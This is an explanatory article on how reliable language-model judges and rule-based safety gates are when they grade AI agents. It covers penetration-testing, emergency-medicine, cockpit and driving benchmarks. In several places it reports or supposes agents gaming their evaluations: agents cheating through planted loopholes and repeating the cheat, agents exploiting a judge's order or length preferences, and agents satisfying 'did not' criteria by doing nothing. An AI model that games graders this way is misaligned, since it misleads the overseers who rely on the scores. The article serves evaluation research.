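Operational security includes avoiding detection and unnecessary activity on the network. One judge did poorly on it but still had the best overall score, because most of the questions were about objectives. A developer who chose a judge by its overall score could therefore pick one that is weak on the questions a simple program can't answer.

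Some judges read only a handful of tool calls, leaving more than a hundred unread, and concluded that the agent had never touched a forbidden account because it did not appear in those few. Other judges misunderstood professional terms or added their own requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 failed an agent for scanning the network too little when the question was whether it had repeated scans needlessly. More specific wording corrected the misunderstandings and the added requirements.

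Each judge graded the tests five times with similar results, so Caldwell and colleagues expect little benefit from a majority vote. Averaging several instructors' grades helps because their errors partly cancel out, but a judge that misreads a question will usually misread it again. The repetitions also add no variety to the evidence, which comes from three tests by one agent on one network. The researchers say that similarly skilled experts did not disagree when grading the same test, but they give no figures. The judges are models from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

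### What a kappa of 0.553 means

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) shows how easily people can misread a figure for agreement. It tests language models in a simulated emergency department, on 195 tasks with 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, 515 of them critical for safety. An agent that fails any of the critical criteria gets a reward of zero. A language model from another company judges 63.5% of the criteria, and software checks most of the others.

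Dent reports a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.553 for the judge. Kappa corrects the observed agreement, p_o, for the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose a judge passes 78% of criteria. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with that pass rate would agree on about 66% of criteria by chance (0.78² + 0.22²). If two gradings agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.56. The judge has achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance, which counts as moderate agreement on a common scale.

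The kappa in *HealthCraft* measures the judge's agreement with itself. According to the appendix, the same judge graded 100 criteria three times. Its verdicts apparently matched in all three gradings for 77 of them, so any two gradings agreed on about 85% of the criteria on average. The main text describes the sample as "dual-graded", which could suggest a comparison with physicians. However, physicians had not yet labelled any of the criteria, so nobody knows how often the judge agrees with physicians.

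Even as a measure of consistency, 0.553 is too low to justify relying on individual verdicts. The judge grades about seven criteria in an average task, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. If each verdict had an independent 85% chance of staying the same in a second grading, all seven would stay the same only about a third of the time. The changes probably cluster on difficult criteria, which would make that figure higher.

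Random inconsistency matters less in an average over hundreds of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24.8% of its 585 runs and GPT-5.4 passed 12.6%, a difference too large to be due to chance. Each model graded the other's runs, which prevents a model from favouring itself, but if one judge is stricter than the other, that will look like a difference between the agents.

Kappa can also be low when agreement is high. In the longest runs, the judge repeated its verdict for 92% of criteria, but kappa was only 0.306. Nearly all of these verdicts were passes, so chance alone would have produced most of the agreement.

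To look for actual errors, Dent rewrote 44 of the judge's criteria as checks on the log of the agent's actions. The judge and the checks disagreed in 63 of 264 cases. In 46 of these, the judge passed the agent for something that the log contained no evidence the agent had done successfully. These cases made up about 22% of the judge's passes in the audit, and five of them involved safety-critical criteria.

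The programmed checks were sometimes wrong too. Because of a fault, the simulator rejected correct orders for blood products, and the judge sensibly gave credit for the attempt. When Dent changed the checks to credit attempts as well, an early version also credited an agent that had never written a valid order. Dent considers only 10 of the 44 checks safe to use in a reward for now, and wants physicians to review another 26.

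### Safety rules written as code

For emergency procedures in light aircraft, rules can replace the judge entirely. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, had 12 language models operate the switches and levers of a simulated cockpit while a human pilot was assumed to be flying. The 73 tasks are based on the handbooks of a Cessna and a Piper. A run succeeds only if two conditions hold:

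success = 1 if every goal is met and no safety rule is broken, otherwise 0

The second condition is a *safety gate*. In an electrical fire, for example, the pilot must not open the cabin vents until the fire is out. If the model opens them too early, the run fails, even if it closes them again.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 72.6%, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of tasks. Across all models, 1,604 of 2,628 runs failed. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model met the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left other required steps undone. A model met every goal but broke a safety rule in only 20 runs.

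The gate therefore changed the result of fewer than 1% of runs. It might matter more for an agent trained on the score, which could learn that breaking a rule is the quickest way to reach the goals.

Unlike a language model judge, the gate gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can trace each of its rules to a passage in the handbook. But it covers only what somebody wrote down, and the benchmark's 259 safety rules are variations on 40. These rules specify settings and the order of actions, so they don't detect a long delay before the next action, which could matter greatly when an engine is on fire.

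A simple gate also can't weigh one danger against another. Several models left a set of avionics on after an electrical fault to keep the radio and navigation working. The handbook says to switch that set off, so the runs failed, whether or not the reason was good in that situation. In driving, a rule against leaving the lane would have failed the drivers who moved over to pass a stopped vehicle.

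A gate can also make learning difficult. On HealthCraft's longest workflows, agents typically met 40 to 60% of the criteria, but Claude passed only 1.0% of its runs and GPT-5.4 passed none. If almost every attempt earns zero, the learning algorithm gets the same reward for a near miss as for a hopeless attempt.

The opposite problem arises with rules that forbid an action, because an agent can satisfy them by doing nothing. When Dent added tasks in which the right decision was to hold back, agents met 96% of the "did not" criteria. Dent warns that training on these criteria could teach an agent to avoid particular mistakes without improving its clinical judgement.

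### Testing a judge

One way to test a judge is to change something that should not affect its verdict, such as the order of two options or the formatting of a report. If the verdict changes, an agent may be able to exploit that feature. The tester has to make sure the change is irrelevant. Shortening a medical report, for instance, may remove something the reader needs.

Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two plans in every test pair. DriveCritic reversed its choice in 18.2% of pairs, so it was right in one order and wrong in the other for each of them. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 76.0% to 76.5%, because reversals that corrected an error were about as common as those that introduced one. These figures imply that DriveCritic was right in both orders for about 67% of pairs and wrong in both for about 15%. The swap test doesn't reveal the errors in that 15%, because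 DriveCritic chose the same wrong plan both times.

Answer length is also worth varying. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that reward models often learn people's preference for long answers, and that evaluators now commonly correct for length. A policy can over-optimise even after this correction, according to the work on direct alignment.

Testers can also check judges with planted loopholes. Roth and colleagues planted theirs to measure how often agents cheat, but their recordings could also be used to test judges, because software already identifies the runs in which an agent used a planted loophole.

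Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 such runs, and agents cheated in 172 of them, in line with the average rate Roth and colleagues found. If the judge detects 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs, it catches 138 cases of cheating, misses 34 and wrongly flags 41 runs. Nearly a quarter of the runs it flags would involve no cheating. Without planted loopholes, experts would have to read all 1,000 runs to learn these figures.

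The tester would need many separate runs. Roth and colleagues found that in series of ten word games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, so the tester would learn much less from ten games in one series than from ten separate games. A planted cheat may also be easier to recognise than a natural one, because opening a file of answers leaves an obvious trace, while a driving plan that exploits a judge's preference for human-looking paths does not.

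### When to ask the experts again

Caldwell et al. and Song et al. both suggest using their judges to train agents. But they measured the judges' agreement with experts on behaviour that had not been optimised to score well with the judges, and that agreement could fall once an agent learns what earns a high score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends checking the final system against human judgements not used in training.

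A newer question is how often experts need to label fresh behaviour during training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites one study of over-optimisation across repeated rounds of training and another that considers frequent audits. A labelling interval set in days or training steps would be hard to transfer between tasks, because policies change at different speeds and reward models learn from different amounts of data.

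Developers can instead relabel when the judge's agreement with experts drops. If a judge normally agrees with experts on 76% of pairs, its agreement on a random sample of 100 will usually fall between 67% and 85%. An expert could label 100 fresh pairs at regular points in training, and a result below 67% would be a reason to stop and collect new comparisons. Reviewing 100 fresh penetration test runs at $94 each would cost about $9,400.
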